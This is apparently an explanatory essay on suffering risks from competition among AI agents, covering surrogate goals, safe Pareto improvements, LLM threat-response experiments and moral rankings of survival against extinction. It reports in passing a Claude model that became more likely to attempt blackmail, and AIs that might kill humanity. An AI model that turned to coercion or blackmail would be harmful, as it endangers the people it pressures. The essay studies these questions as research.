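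Fine-tuning came closest to making the responses match, with the three-step method just behind and the prompt much worse. The three-step method had the fewest unwanted effects on behavior when there was no threat. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for other reasons, it changed the models' chance of intervening by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. When the method was used with GPT-3.5, however, the model refused to rewrite so many threats that the researchers got usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

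In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to write prompts that made the models sometimes give in to threats but ignore pointless ones. This is a reason to doubt that AI agents will have sensible policies towards threats by default, although the models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old.

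These experiments tested only the target's side. No threatener had to choose between the two threats or decide whether the model's reaction was genuine, so the experiments show that developers can build the honeypot but not that anyone would target it. The researchers add that real targets have more than two options. A business owner might answer negative advertisements with positive ones, for example, but it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

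The "desperate" Claude that became more likely to attempt blackmail gives a little evidence about how models might use threats. It shows that a language model can turn to coercion when something pushes it in that direction, but not that a model would carry out a threat at a loss to itself after a refusal, which is the step that causes the suffering in the extortion example. Carrying out blackmail also usually means revealing a secret, which takes almost no effort and creates no new victims.

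### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) study people who have representatives, such as AI agents, negotiate for them. By default, the people would tell their representatives to do the best they can. The paper examines whether they could instead agree on new instructions that rule out some strategies and change how the representatives value the outcomes, so that nobody can end up worse off than under the default. The people needn't agree on what a fair deal would be or know how their representatives will play.

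Replacing a war with a lottery is another example. In a game of Chicken over a prize of 100, two agents could both demand 55 and end up in a fight worth 40 to each of them. They could instead agree in advance to settle clashing demands by drawing lots with the same odds as the war. Each would then expect 50 rather than 40, because the lottery avoids the losses from fighting. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent and suggests that AIs could also simulate the war and honour the result. A lottery would be safer, though, if detailed simulations can contain minds that suffer.

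The lottery also changes what each agent wants to demand. Without it, an agent would demand 55 only if it thought the other would probably settle for less. With it, an agent does better by demanding 55 whatever the other does, since it gets 55 instead of 50 against a flexible rival and 50 instead of 45 against a stubborn one. Two agents that both accept the lottery come to no harm, but an agent used to making high demands may end up at war when it meets one that doesn't accept the lottery.

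### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines when agents would choose such improvements for themselves. Each agent submits a computer program that can read the other program's code before acting. A renegotiating program works out what would happen if both sides followed their original plans. If the result is wasteful and the two programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise each follows its original plan.

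In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their owners. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, while slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth 0. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot, there is no meeting. Renegotiating programs could then fall back on slot 3, which both owners prefer to not meeting.

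The agents might still disagree about which improvement to adopt, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a whole set of outcomes it would accept. The programs then pick an outcome from the overlap. Under certain conditions, each agent does at least as well in its own estimation by using a program that guarantees a minimum payoff, and if both use one, player i receives at least

floor for i = the lowest payoff i gets in any efficient outcome

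An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, so the floor is 1 for each owner. With this floor, neither side ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. An agent can safely offer its rival the floor, because the rival could have got the same by conceding and so gains nothing by being more stubborn.

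In the extortion example, the outcome is efficient if no threat is made or if the target concedes, so the floors are 0 for the threatener and −30 for the target. Carrying out the threat leaves both below their floors, at −5 and −100. The target could reach the floor by destroying its hardware instead of handing it over, and nobody would suffer.

But the threatener would then lose nothing when a threat failed, so threatening would pay even if targets conceded only one time in a thousand. A target that offered this fallback to everyone could lose its hardware again and again to rivals that would otherwise have left it alone. The conditions on the guarantee matter for this reason:

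- Each agent can read the other's program exactly, and they choose their programs independently.
- Each agent is certain that its rival won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate or for offering the fallback.
- An agent that expects the same payoff either way chooses to accept more outcomes.

In an April 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni questions some of these conditions. Unpublished work suggests the main argument may survive when one agent commits before the other, but this needs checking. DiGiovanni also says the program in the proof needs reworking, because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation. Making the offer conditional looks straightforward but also needs checking.

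Even if the conditions hold, agents are guaranteed only the floor, and DiGiovanni and colleagues show that they can fail to agree on anything better. The guarantee also protects only what the agents care about. If two rivals are indifferent to the people caught between them, an outcome can be efficient and still be terrible for those people.

### Why agents might opt out

In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk published an analysis of three reasons why an agent might decline a safe Pareto improvement. It may fear that its rivals will demand more once conflict is less harmful. It may want to signal aggression, since declining can make it look more willing to fight. And agents may each insist on a different improvement, which recreates the bargaining problem they were trying to avoid.

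In DiGiovanni's example of such bargaining, two agents choose the values of a powerful successor AI. One demands half of the influence over those values. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiating programs, they make the same demands, but if these demands clash, both try to seize control without using the device, which is a much less destructive conflict. Renegotiation helps both agents only if the more aggressive one would have demanded 80 per cent anyway.

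An agent could therefore take part only with rivals that would have made the same demands if it had opted out. DiGiovanni calls this "participation independence" and also discusses a stricter test, "foreknowledge independence". Under that test, a rival must demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the agent would opt out. For example, a rival might demand 60 per cent from everybody because it expects most agents to take part, but it would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known that this agent would opt out. That rival would pass the first test and fail the stricter one. Researchers haven't settled which test agents would use.

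Under the stricter test, an agent may have to adopt its surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. If it sets its demands first, it may ask for more, because it expects threats to target a goal it doesn't yet have and so doesn't care about them. Once it has the surrogate goal, it does care about those threats, which gives it a reason not to inflate its demands. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, raises the same possibility and says that advanced AIs will most likely be better placed than people to implement safe Pareto improvements.

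DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use surrogate goals by default, though not with overwhelming probability, and worries that early decisions could rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its own values without human approval, as a precaution. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests making an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach a human.

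## Would the suffering outweigh the happiness?

Races, miserable digital workers, wars and executed threats could each cause suffering on an astronomical scale. The future as a whole would be net-negative only if that suffering outweighed all the happiness, which depends on how many lives are bad and how bad they are. Suppose each good life is worth +1, each bad life is worth −k, and a share f of all lives are bad. The average life is then worth

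(1 − f) − kf = 1 − (1 + k)f

so the total is negative when

f > 1/(1 + k)

| How bad a bad life is, compared with how good a good one is (k) | Share of bad lives above which the total is negative |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

Here k covers how long the suffering lasts as well as how intense it is. (People who give suffering extra moral weight would use a higher k.)

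Competition could raise k by making the good lives less good, even if no one suffers more. If contented workers are at +0.9 and miserable ones at −0.9, the total turns negative once more than half the workers are miserable. If low pay and long hours cut the contented workers to +0.1, k rises from 1 to 9, and the total turns negative once more than 10 per cent are miserable. Low pay needn't have this effect, though. Hanson's ems are poor but relax in luxurious virtual worlds.

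### The case for a positive balance

Bostrom assumed in 2003 that a civilisation able to settle space on a massive scale could probably also provide the "minimally favorable conditions required for future lives to be worth living". Sotala and Gloor quote this and reply that people don't always use the abilities they have. For example, by one estimate, 795 million people were going hungry while a third of all food went to waste.

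A better reason for optimism is that people want the future to go well, for selfish and unselfish reasons, and hardly anyone wants it to go badly for its own sake. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) develop this argument in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* by comparing what future agents will want for others with what we would want after ideal reflection. The two could be parallel (future agents value what we would value), orthogonal (they value things that are neutral to us) or anti-parallel (they value exactly what we would consider bad).

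Agents whose values drift away from ours are very unlikely to end up wanting the exact opposite, because there are so many other things to want. An AI that only wants paperclips, for example, has no particular dislike of happy people. Sadism and hatred exist, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz think they make up a small part of what people want for others. They also note that societies have rules against hurting people but not against helping them, which makes harmful wishes harder to act on.

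Agents with orthogonal values could still cause enormous suffering as a side effect, such as by using sentient workers as tools. Those workers might greatly outnumber the agents in charge. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this, but they expect minds created to be happy to matter more.

That idea comes from Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* A technologically advanced civilisation could run software that produces as much pleasure as possible from each unit of energy. Shulman calls computing hardware used in this way "hedonium" and its painful counterpart "dolorium". If a civilisation spent a noticeable part of its resources on either, the welfare of humans and animals would be negligible by comparison, and so, probably, would that of computers built for other tasks. The total would then be roughly

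(energy spent on hedonium × H) − (energy spent on dolorium × D)

where H is the pleasure and D the pain produced per unit of energy. If H and D are equal, the total is positive whenever there is more hedonium than dolorium. Shulman thinks quite weak benevolence could ensure this, or even a few agents who turned themselves into hedonium for their own enjoyment.

Nobody knows how efficient such minds would be, but the human body suggests a lot of room for improvement. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that the brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, that only part of this supports conscious experience, and that only part of that goes into the most intense experiences. If those fractions were a tenth and a twentieth, which are guesses, intense experience would take just 0.1 per cent of the body's energy. A mind that used all its energy for intense experience could then be 1,000 times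 as efficient as the human body at producing it.

Suppose that each unit of resources spent on miserable workers yields −1 and each unit spent on hedonium yields +1,000. If a share x of all resources goes to hedonium and the rest to workers, the total is zero when

1,000x = 1 − x, so x = 1/1,001 ≈ 0.1%

A civilisation that spent 0.2 per cent of its resources on hedonium would therefore have a positive total even if every worker in it was miserable. This depends heavily on the factor of 1,000, which may be too high for digital workers. They have no bodies to maintain, so they may waste much less energy than humans do. If hedonium was only ten times as efficient, the civilisation would need to spend about 9 per cent.

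### Would competition leave anything for happy minds?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate the value of all futures in which humanity or its successors settle space, competitive or not. They are optimistic partly because they expect a civilisation that survives long enough to settle space to be well coordinated. The argument that a competitive future would be net-negative starts from the assumption that the civilisation is not well coordinated, which removes this reason for optimism.

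They use made-up numbers to illustrate how much this could matter. On a moral view that values both happiness and the absence of suffering, they value space settlement at +100 if good agents control it and −5 if indifferent agents do. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected value is +47.5. Their optimism similarly depends on good futures containing more value than bad ones contain disvalue, not on most futures being good. They expect this because only agents who care about happiness will use resources efficiently to create it. But if competition leaves indifferent agents in control, the value in their example is −5. The future as a whole can therefore have a very positive expected value even if a competitive future has a negative one.

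Competition could gradually reduce how much suffering generous owners can offset. Suppose they own half the economy and spend 0.2 per cent of their income on hedonium. That is 0.1 per cent of all income, roughly enough to offset the suffering of workers at −1 throughout the economy. The other owners reinvest everything and grow by 10 per cent per period, while the generous owners reinvest the remaining 99.8 per cent of their income and grow by 9.98 per cent. After 10,000 periods, the generous owners' share of the economy has fallen to 14 per cent, and their spending offsets only 28 per cent of the suffering.

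They could avoid this by waiting. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that competition over very long periods selects for patience rather than selfishness. Patient owners who wanted to create happy minds would reinvest everything, just as selfish owners do, and start spending only when they had nothing left to gain by growing. In the example they would still own half the economy, about 500 times as much as they needed. They would also have let 10,000 periods of suffering pass, but if the economy grew by 10 per cent in each, nearly all the lives would still lie ahead.

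Waiting works only if competition eventually eases. Owners who must spend on defence forever can't safely divert much to happy minds, however patient they are. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also quote Tomasik's reply. He considers Christiano's argument valid but doubts that very patient altruists would outcompete governments and companies with shorter horizons. He points out that humane values have only "a mild degree of control" over the world today, so he would be surprised if they had much more in the far future.

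Hedonic Treader, a commenter on Shulman's post, doubts that an uncoordinated civilisation would produce much hedonium or dolorium (matter optimised for pleasure or suffering), because selection would favour agents that reproduced over those that spent their resources on pleasure. If that is right, the total again depends on how the workers feel rather than on optimised minds.

### Optimised suffering

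The same commenter points out that hedonium and dolorium are likely to appear together. If powerful groups want to create happy minds, their rivals can extort resources from them by threatening to create suffering ones. If nobody powerful cares about pleasure or pain, such threats are useless, but nobody powerful has a reason to create happy minds either.

Suppose that workers are at −1 per unit of resources, that 0.2 per cent of resources goes to hedonium, and that carrying out threats uses another 0.1 per cent to create dolorium, which produces suffering as efficiently as hedonium produces happiness. Averaged over all resources, the hedonium contributes +2, the dolorium −1 and the workers about −1, so the total is almost zero. If threats used more than 0.1 per cent, the total would be negative.

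Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect blackmail to use few resources, because uncooperative acts make everyone worse off. That gives agents a reason to avoid carrying out threats, but private information and clashing commitments can still lead them to do so. Sotala and Gloor think Shulman's argument makes it look unlikely that suffering would outweigh happiness, unless a singleton without compassion stops anyone from creating optimised happiness. They also think the possibility of extortion makes astronomical suffering more likely, though happiness could still outweigh it.

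Agents could also bargain with promises of happiness. For example, a rival that cares about neither pleasure nor pain could offer to create a billion happy minds in exchange for some computer hardware. A promise like this creates happiness when the two sides reach a deal, whereas a threat creates suffering when they don't, so better bargaining should lead to more happiness and less suffering. However, an agent has to use resources to keep its promise each time the other side accepts, while a successful threat takes almost none. That gives an agent with no scruples a reason to prefer threats, provided that its targets give in often enough.

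### Are pain and pleasure equally efficient?

Shulman assumes by default that H equals D, because intense pleasure and intense pain seem to require similar mental features, such as memory and a connection to decision-making. This assumption could hold even if the worst pain people know is stronger than the best pleasure, because that difference may come from evolution. Animals evolved pain and pleasure because these helped them reproduce, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz report several reasons, which they credit to Shulman, why evolution would have made pain stronger.

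An animal loses far more offspring by dying of an injury than it can gain from any single meal or mating. Animals also escape pain as fast as they can and prolong pleasure, so pain is briefer and has to be more intense for them to learn as much from it. Pleasures fade because an animal that never got bored of eating would neglect everything else. An engineer who wanted to create as much pleasure as possible would face none of these constraints.

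Another commenter, Gwern, objects that the asymmetry may be physical. There are far more ways for a body to be broken than to be healthy, so if pleasure goes with order and pain with disorder, pleasure will always take more effort to create and maintain. Shulman replies that evolution linked pain to damage because the link was useful, and that an artificial mind needn't have it. His reply seems right for a mind built purely to feel pleasure, but it is less reassuring about workers, whose feelings may have to track whether real tasks are going well.

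Simon Knutsson (2017) doubts that the question makes sense. Nobody could say whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient without knowing what counts as one unit of each, and Knutsson thinks pleasure and pain have the same problem. Philosophers have proposed using the smallest difference a person can notice as the unit. But a machine could then score very high by passing through countless tiny steps of pain, without suffering in any way that seemed especially severe.

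Shulman suggests looking at how agents trade off pleasure against pain in their choices, and at how many neurons each involves. Knutsson replies that it isn't clear how we could use data about the choices of existing people and animals to predict what future hardware will produce. He adds that hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to build than hardware for pleasure, even if both used the same amount of energy to run.

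This objection is a problem for pessimists too. If pleasure and pain have no common unit, nobody can say that a future contains more suffering than happiness, and premise 3 is as meaningless as the claim that H equals D.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions the symmetry in a different way. On one view of motivation, people mainly try to satisfy needs and desires that bother them, and pleasure is what relief feels like. A perfectly content mind would then have nothing better to look forward to, and no amount of engineering could produce a pleasure to match the worst pain. This view would be a serious problem for Shulman, but it doesn't fit very well with unexpected pleasures, such as hearing a good song on the radio when one wanted nothing.

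Symmetry is a reasonable starting point, but it rests on the absence of known differences, not on measurement. How much a mistake would matter depends on how agents divide their spending. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that future agents will spend 40 times as much on things we would value as on their opposites. If all of that went to hedonium and dolorium, the total would be positive as long as D was less than 40 times H. If there were a 10 per cent chance that D is 100 times H and a 90 per cent chance that they are equal, the expected value of D would be about 11 times H. Spending at 40 to 1 would then still give a positive expected total, but spending at 10 to 1 would not.

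### The critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz

Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, complains that Brauner and Grosse-Holz left out many relevant arguments, and points to DiGiovanni's 2021 rebuttal. DiGiovanni considers 10 to 1 the highest reasonable ratio. Agents that spread through space will tend to be those that favour creating more life, and more life can bring more suffering even if nobody intends it. Future agents could therefore share the values of most people today and still cause a great deal of suffering by acting on them.

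The difference matters most if we count only suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a 20 per cent chance that the universe already contains beings we would care about on reflection, and guess that future agents would then spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on helping them. At 40 to 1, agents spend the equivalent of 2.5 per cent on creating suffering and about 5 per cent (20% × 25% × 97.5%) on relieving it. At 10 to 1, they spend 10 per cent on creating it and 4.5 per cent on relieving it. Both ratios are guesses, so the calculation mainly shows how much the answer depends on which one is used.

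DiGiovanni also argues that many people who expect a good future have a complicated idea of what "good" means. If a valuable life needs friendship, achievement and contact with reality as well as pleasure, a galaxy of hedonium may be worth very little. Disvalue seems simpler, because intense pain is terrible on its own. Someone who holds this view can't rely on the factor of 1,000. If a unit of resources spent on good lives was worth no more than +1, at least half of all resources would have to go to good lives to offset workers at −1.

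Sotala and Gloor point out that many things have to go right for a life to be good, which supports the same conclusion. If a good life depends on ten independent conditions and each holds 90 per cent of the time, only 35 per cent of lives will meet all ten. Sotala and Gloor also cite research suggesting that bad events affect people more than good ones do. On average, people never fully recover from disability, divorce or the death of a spouse, while the boost from a wedding or a new job fades almost completely.

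These findings describe humans, and digital minds might be different. Once somebody has designed a mind that meets all ten conditions, they can copy it a trillion times, and every copy will start with the same advantages. But an owner could copy a miserable mind just as easily, so copying makes the result more extreme without making it better on average. The evidence about bad events also may not apply to minds whose designers can choose how quickly a mood fades.

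DiGiovanni accepts that preventing extinction probably has positive expected value for people who care only about welfare and don't give suffering much more weight than happiness. The disagreement with Brauner and Grosse-Holz is therefore partly moral. Their main factual disagreement is about how kind and cooperative future agents will be.

### What the estimates measure

Extrapolating from today's world gives no clear answer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a rough model of a civilisation like ours that spreads through space with its farm animals and wildlife. Total welfare was positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, mainly because of happy humans, but negative when they used the square root of that number, because of suffering wild animals. The weighting matters so much because an animal with a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person counts for a ten-thousandth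 as much as a person under the first method and a hundredth as much under the second.

The model left out digital minds, which could outnumber all the others. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* suggests that our terrible treatment of animals may be a bad sign for artificial minds that we come to see mainly as tools.

Tomasik estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevented. One of his reasons is that life on planets captures only a tiny fraction of the energy stars give off. A civilisation that captured more could run vastly more minds, which would probably mean more suffering unless hardly any of them suffered. He leaves happiness out of the estimate, though he says settling space would plausibly increase it too. His figure therefore supports premise 2 but is almost no evidence for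 or against premise 3.

Anthis does include happiness. He listed arguments for and against human expansion into space, scored how strongly each one supported a good or bad outcome, and combined his own and other people's scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent and weakly positive 30 per cent. It was almost never highly positive. These percentages show how often different methods gave each answer, not how likely each outcome is. Many of the arguments also overlap, so it is easy to count the same evidence twice. Anthis advises readers to be very sceptical of all such estimates.

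The specialists whom Caviola and Saad surveyed were more optimistic than Anthis, but they were forecasting only the first ten years of digital minds.

More recent work compares the future with the best one we could achieve. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calculates the future's expected value by multiplying the chance that humanity survives by how good the future will be if it does. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in that series, gives an example in which the risk of extinction is 20 per cent and surviving futures achieve an average of 10 per cent of the best feasible value. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the maximum (0.8 × 0.1). Eliminating the risk of extinction would add 2 percentage points, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72, or 36 times as much.

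Surviving futures could average 10 per cent of the best feasible value even if most of them were worse than extinction. Suppose extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 100. If 15 per cent of surviving futures are at 100 and the other 85 per cent are at −6, the average is about 10. But a future that achieves a tiny fraction of the best feasible value isn't necessarily unpleasant. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026) includes the suggestion that our own world might achieve only a tiny fraction even if all its harm and pain were gone.

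MacAskill also discusses the idea that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, so that doing badly on any one of them loses most of the value. A future that scored 50 per cent on each of five factors would achieve only 3 per cent of what was possible. Multiplying positive fractions can bring the total close to zero, but it can be negative only if at least one factor can fall below zero, as the average welfare of digital workers could.

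## Is a competitive future worse than extinction?

Anyone who judges a future by adding up its happiness and subtracting its suffering must rank one with more suffering than happiness below an empty universe. A future that might turn out well or terribly, which is the kind we face, is harder to rank. People whose moral views don't rely on this sum can reach different conclusions in both cases.

### A future that might go either way

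Suppose that extinction is worth 0, and that a competitive future has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +1 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −1. Its expected value is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.2

A classical utilitarian therefore prefers it to extinction. If suffering counts w times as much as happiness, the expected value becomes 0.6 − 0.4w, which is negative when w is above 1.5. Someone who thinks suffering matters twice as much would prefer extinction.

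The threshold of 1.5 assumes that the good future contains no suffering and the bad one no happiness. Suppose instead that the good future has 3 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, while the bad one has 2 of happiness and 3 of suffering. The totals are still +1 and −1, but the expected value is now

0.6(3 − 2w) + 0.4(2 − 3w) = 2.6 − 2.4w

This is negative when w is above about 1.08. If most futures contain huge amounts of both happiness and suffering, giving even slightly more weight to suffering can change the ranking.

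People who are averse to risk may prefer extinction even if they weigh happiness and suffering equally. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explores this using a decision theory that Lara Buchak developed. It starts from the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the improvement's probability. If the function is just the probability, the result is the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might square the probability, which in the 60/40 example gives

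−1 + 2 × 0.6² = −0.28

In Pettigrew's own model, a long happy future is worth 10^19 and a long miserable one −10^19. The chance of the happy future is one in 100,000 and that of the miserable one is one in ten million, so ordinary expected value strongly favours survival. Squaring reduces the weight of the happy future to one in ten billion and roughly doubles the weight of the miserable one. Hastening extinction then becomes the better option. Pettigrew takes no position on whether to accept this conclusion or reject the ethical assumptions behind it.

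Mogensen replies that extinction isn't a safe option either. The rest of the universe may contain enormous amounts of happiness or suffering, so the total is uncertain whatever happens on Earth, and a gamble on Earth's future adds little to the overall risk. When Mogensen adds a crude guess about the rest of the universe to Pettigrew's numbers, survival still ranks above extinction, even if a person raises the probabilities to the power of 21 instead of squaring them. This reassurance is strange because it makes the ranking depend on guesses about life in distant galaxies.

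### How moral views rank the two

The table assumes that extinction is painless and leaves no minds behind. Only the last two rows include what people alive today would lose by dying.

| Moral view | Future known to be net-negative | 60/40 future |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Extinction is better | Survival is better |
| Prioritarianism | Extinction is better | Depends on the extra weight given to the worst off |
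| Asymmetry between creating happy and miserable lives | Extinction is better | Either is acceptable |
| Negative utilitarianism | Extinction is better | Extinction is better |
| Person-affecting view that counts only people alive now | Survival is better | Survival is better |
| Rights-based views | Nobody may kill to bring about extinction | Nobody may kill to bring about extinction |

Prioritarians think that helping someone matters more the worse off that person is. Suppose everyone's life is at +1 in the good future and −1 in the bad one, and a prioritarian counts these lives as +0.9 and −1.2. A 60 per cent chance of the good future and a 40 per cent chance of the bad one is then worth +0.06 per life, slightly better than extinction at 0. If a life at −1 counts as −1.5 instead, the same gamble is worth −0.06. A prioritarian can also prefer extinction to a future that is certain to contain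 more happiness than suffering. If 55 per cent of lives are at +1 and 45 per cent are at −1, total welfare is positive, but counting those lives as +0.9 and −1.2 gives the future a value of −0.045 per life.

Other ways of adding up welfare can change the ranking in either direction. On *critical-level* views, adding a life improves the world only if the life is better than some positive threshold. Mogensen points out that Hanson's economy of short-lived copies looks like a moral catastrophe on these views, even if every copy is glad to exist. If the threshold is 0.2, a trillion contented workers with welfare of +0.1 each would make the future 100 billion units worse than extinction.

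Average utilitarianism judges a world by the average welfare of everyone in it, including past animals. If wild animals have had bad lives, averaging −0.5 for example, adding digital workers at −0.1 raises the average, so a net-negative future could be better than extinction. Most specialists find this very implausible. Mogensen also discusses a view on which the best lives contain goods that no number of slightly bad lives can outweigh. On that view, a few flourishing owners could justify any number of mildly unhappy workers, though this is much harder to believe about workers in agony.

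### Creating happy and miserable people

According to the Asymmetry, we should avoid creating miserable lives but have no duty to create happy ones. This seems to favour extinction even over a wonderful future, because any large population will include some miserable lives, and the happy lives seem to count for nothing.

In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) rejects that inference. In one of his cases, Adam has a good life and we can create three more people. Eve and Cain would also have good lives, but Abel's would be slightly bad. Abel would have a complaint if we created him, and nobody would have one if we didn't. But Thomas thinks the good lives of Eve and Cain may justify creating all three, though they can't make it obligatory.

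Mogensen has an argument for the same conclusion, which compares three worlds:

- The first contains one person, at +5.
- The second adds two people, each at +1.
- The third contains the same three people as the second, but one of the added people is at −1 and the other is at +5.

The Asymmetry implies that the first world isn't better than the second, which only adds lives worth living. The third world seems better than the second, because one person gains 4 and another loses 2. So the first world can't be better than the third, even though the third contains a miserable life. This result blocks the argument for an empty universe, but it doesn't show that survival is better. Mogensen warns that the neutrality of happy lives can cancel out good things as well as bad ones.

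Thomas also extends the Asymmetry to risky choices. In the version he sketches, whether to create additional people depends on their expected total welfare, which counts against creating them only if it is negative. The 60/40 future has an expected welfare of +0.2, so creating it is permissible but not a duty. If the odds were 40/60, the expected welfare would be −0.2, which would be a reason to prefer extinction, though the deaths of people alive today would still be a reason against it.

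Some person-affecting views ignore everyone who doesn't yet exist. On these views, extinction is bad because it kills people who want to go on living, and a billion years of misery among future digital workers is no reason to prefer extinction. This makes it simple to rank extinction against a competitive future, but few people would accept that the workers' misery doesn't count.

Neutrality about extra lives is also hard to define. Suppose that adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before. Then adding Beom-seok at +5 and adding him at +6 are each exactly as good as not adding him, so the two additions are equally good. But he is better off at +6, and nobody is worse off. Philosophers who want to keep neutrality usually say instead that the worlds with and without Beom-seok can't be compared this precisely.

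### Does negative utilitarianism favour an empty universe?

Negative utilitarians rank outcomes only by how much suffering they contain, so they prefer painless extinction to any future with suffering in it, however happy its other inhabitants are. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that the theory would support using a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly.

As stated, Smart's argument leaves out animals. Killing all humans reduces total suffering only if what happens afterwards is no worse, so the theory supports ending all sentient life more clearly than it supports human extinction. Including animals fixes the argument, but the conclusion is no more attractive.

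In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies that the objection gives people no reason to prefer classical utilitarianism, which faces a similar problem. A classical utilitarian would have to approve of killing everybody and replacing them with happier beings if the extra happiness outweighed all the harm done. A competitive future makes this case less far-fetched, because an AI company might claim that its digital minds would make better use of our resources. Knutsson's reply weakens the case for preferring classical utilitarianism, but someone could reasonably reject both theories.

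Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) revises negative utilitarianism, basing it on needs so that it doesn't require anyone to end all sentient life. Mogensen says that few contemporary philosophers take the theory seriously. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* disputes that the theory lacks support and lists academics who hold it or a similar view.

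Rights-based views separate which outcome is better from what anyone may do. Killing everyone would violate billions of people's rights, even if the alternative was a net-negative future. But creating workers that suffer could violate rights too. Sotala and Gloor suggest that a mind that suffers enormously and can't escape may be denied its right to autonomy. Someone who accepts both claims can oppose causing extinction without welcoming every future in which humanity survives.

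If rights or justice also affect how good an outcome is, we again face the problem that an empty universe might rank as best. Mogensen argues that the fewest injustices will happen if no more people come into existence. The natural reply is that other things matter besides avoiding injustice, and a world can be worth having even if some people in it are wronged.

### Human extinction may not end the competition

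These rankings compare survival with a universe that has no Earth-originating minds. But human extinction could leave digital minds behind. If AI systems kill humanity and go on competing with each other, their digital workers might suffer as much as they would have under human owners.

The difference depends on what causes the extinction. An engineered pandemic would probably spare most animals, since diseases rarely spread between distantly related species. Wild animals could then keep living and suffering until the brightening Sun boils the oceans in one or two billion years. Mogensen notes that Ord attributes about a fifth of this century's existential risk to engineered pandemics and most of it to AI. Ord's figures include catastrophes that don't kill everyone, but they suggest human extinction could easily leave powerful AI systems behind.

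Suppose human extinction is equally likely to leave competing AIs whose future is worth −1 or to leave nothing. Someone who counts suffering double would value human extinction at 0.5 × (−2) = −1. They would value the 60/40 future at 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, which is worse than an empty universe but better than human extinction. The result would be different if the AIs felt nothing, because their future would then be worth zero.

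Tomasik suspects that even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would cause suffering. It would need science, factories and a lot of intelligent labour, and might experiment on sentient creatures or use subroutines that can suffer.

### What if aliens would settle space instead?

Extinction on Earth might also leave our region of space to aliens. Tomasik considers whether that could make survival better, even for people who care only about suffering. He assumes that settlement by aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering, while settlement guided by human values would cause half a unit, because humans are probably more compassionate than the average civilisation. If human values were sure to stay in control, settlement from Earth would cause less expected suffering than extinction whenever the chance that aliens would otherwise settle our region was above 50 per cent.

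But a rogue AI or evolutionary pressures may keep human values from shaping the future. Tomasik calls the chance of this Q and assumes that the result would be as bad as alien settlement. Expected suffering from Earth is then 1 × Q + 0.5 × (1 − Q). If Q is 50 per cent, this comes to 0.75, so settlement from Earth reduces expected suffering only if P, the chance that aliens would otherwise come, is above 75 per cent. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident, and he thinks that 50 per cent may be too low for Q.

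The threshold changes if a rogue AI isn't as bad as aliens. Suppose a rogue AI causes no suffering, and aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to one. Expected suffering is then 0.25 from Earth and 0.5 × P from aliens, so Earth's is lower if P is above 50 per cent.

If nobody controls the overall outcome in the competitive future, human compassion doesn't determine it, so Q is 100 per cent. Settlement from Earth then causes 1 unit of suffering, while alien settlement is expected to cause P units. Settlement from Earth is therefore expected to cause more suffering, unless aliens are certain to come, in which case the amounts are equal.

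All of this depends on the guess that human values would halve the suffering. Tomasik argues that this guess may be wrong because humans would tend to simulate minds like their own, which may be more likely to suffer than the minds aliens would simulate.

### Can later generations correct the mistake?

Kruus argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that we may have little or no idea whether the long-term future is good or bad overall. He finds that if our ignorance is deep enough, reducing existential risk does less good per dollar than some global health charities. But ignorance can also be a reason to keep humanity alive. Later generations will know more, and they could decide not to settle space if they concluded it would be a mistake, whereas nobody can undo extinction. People call this the option value of survival.

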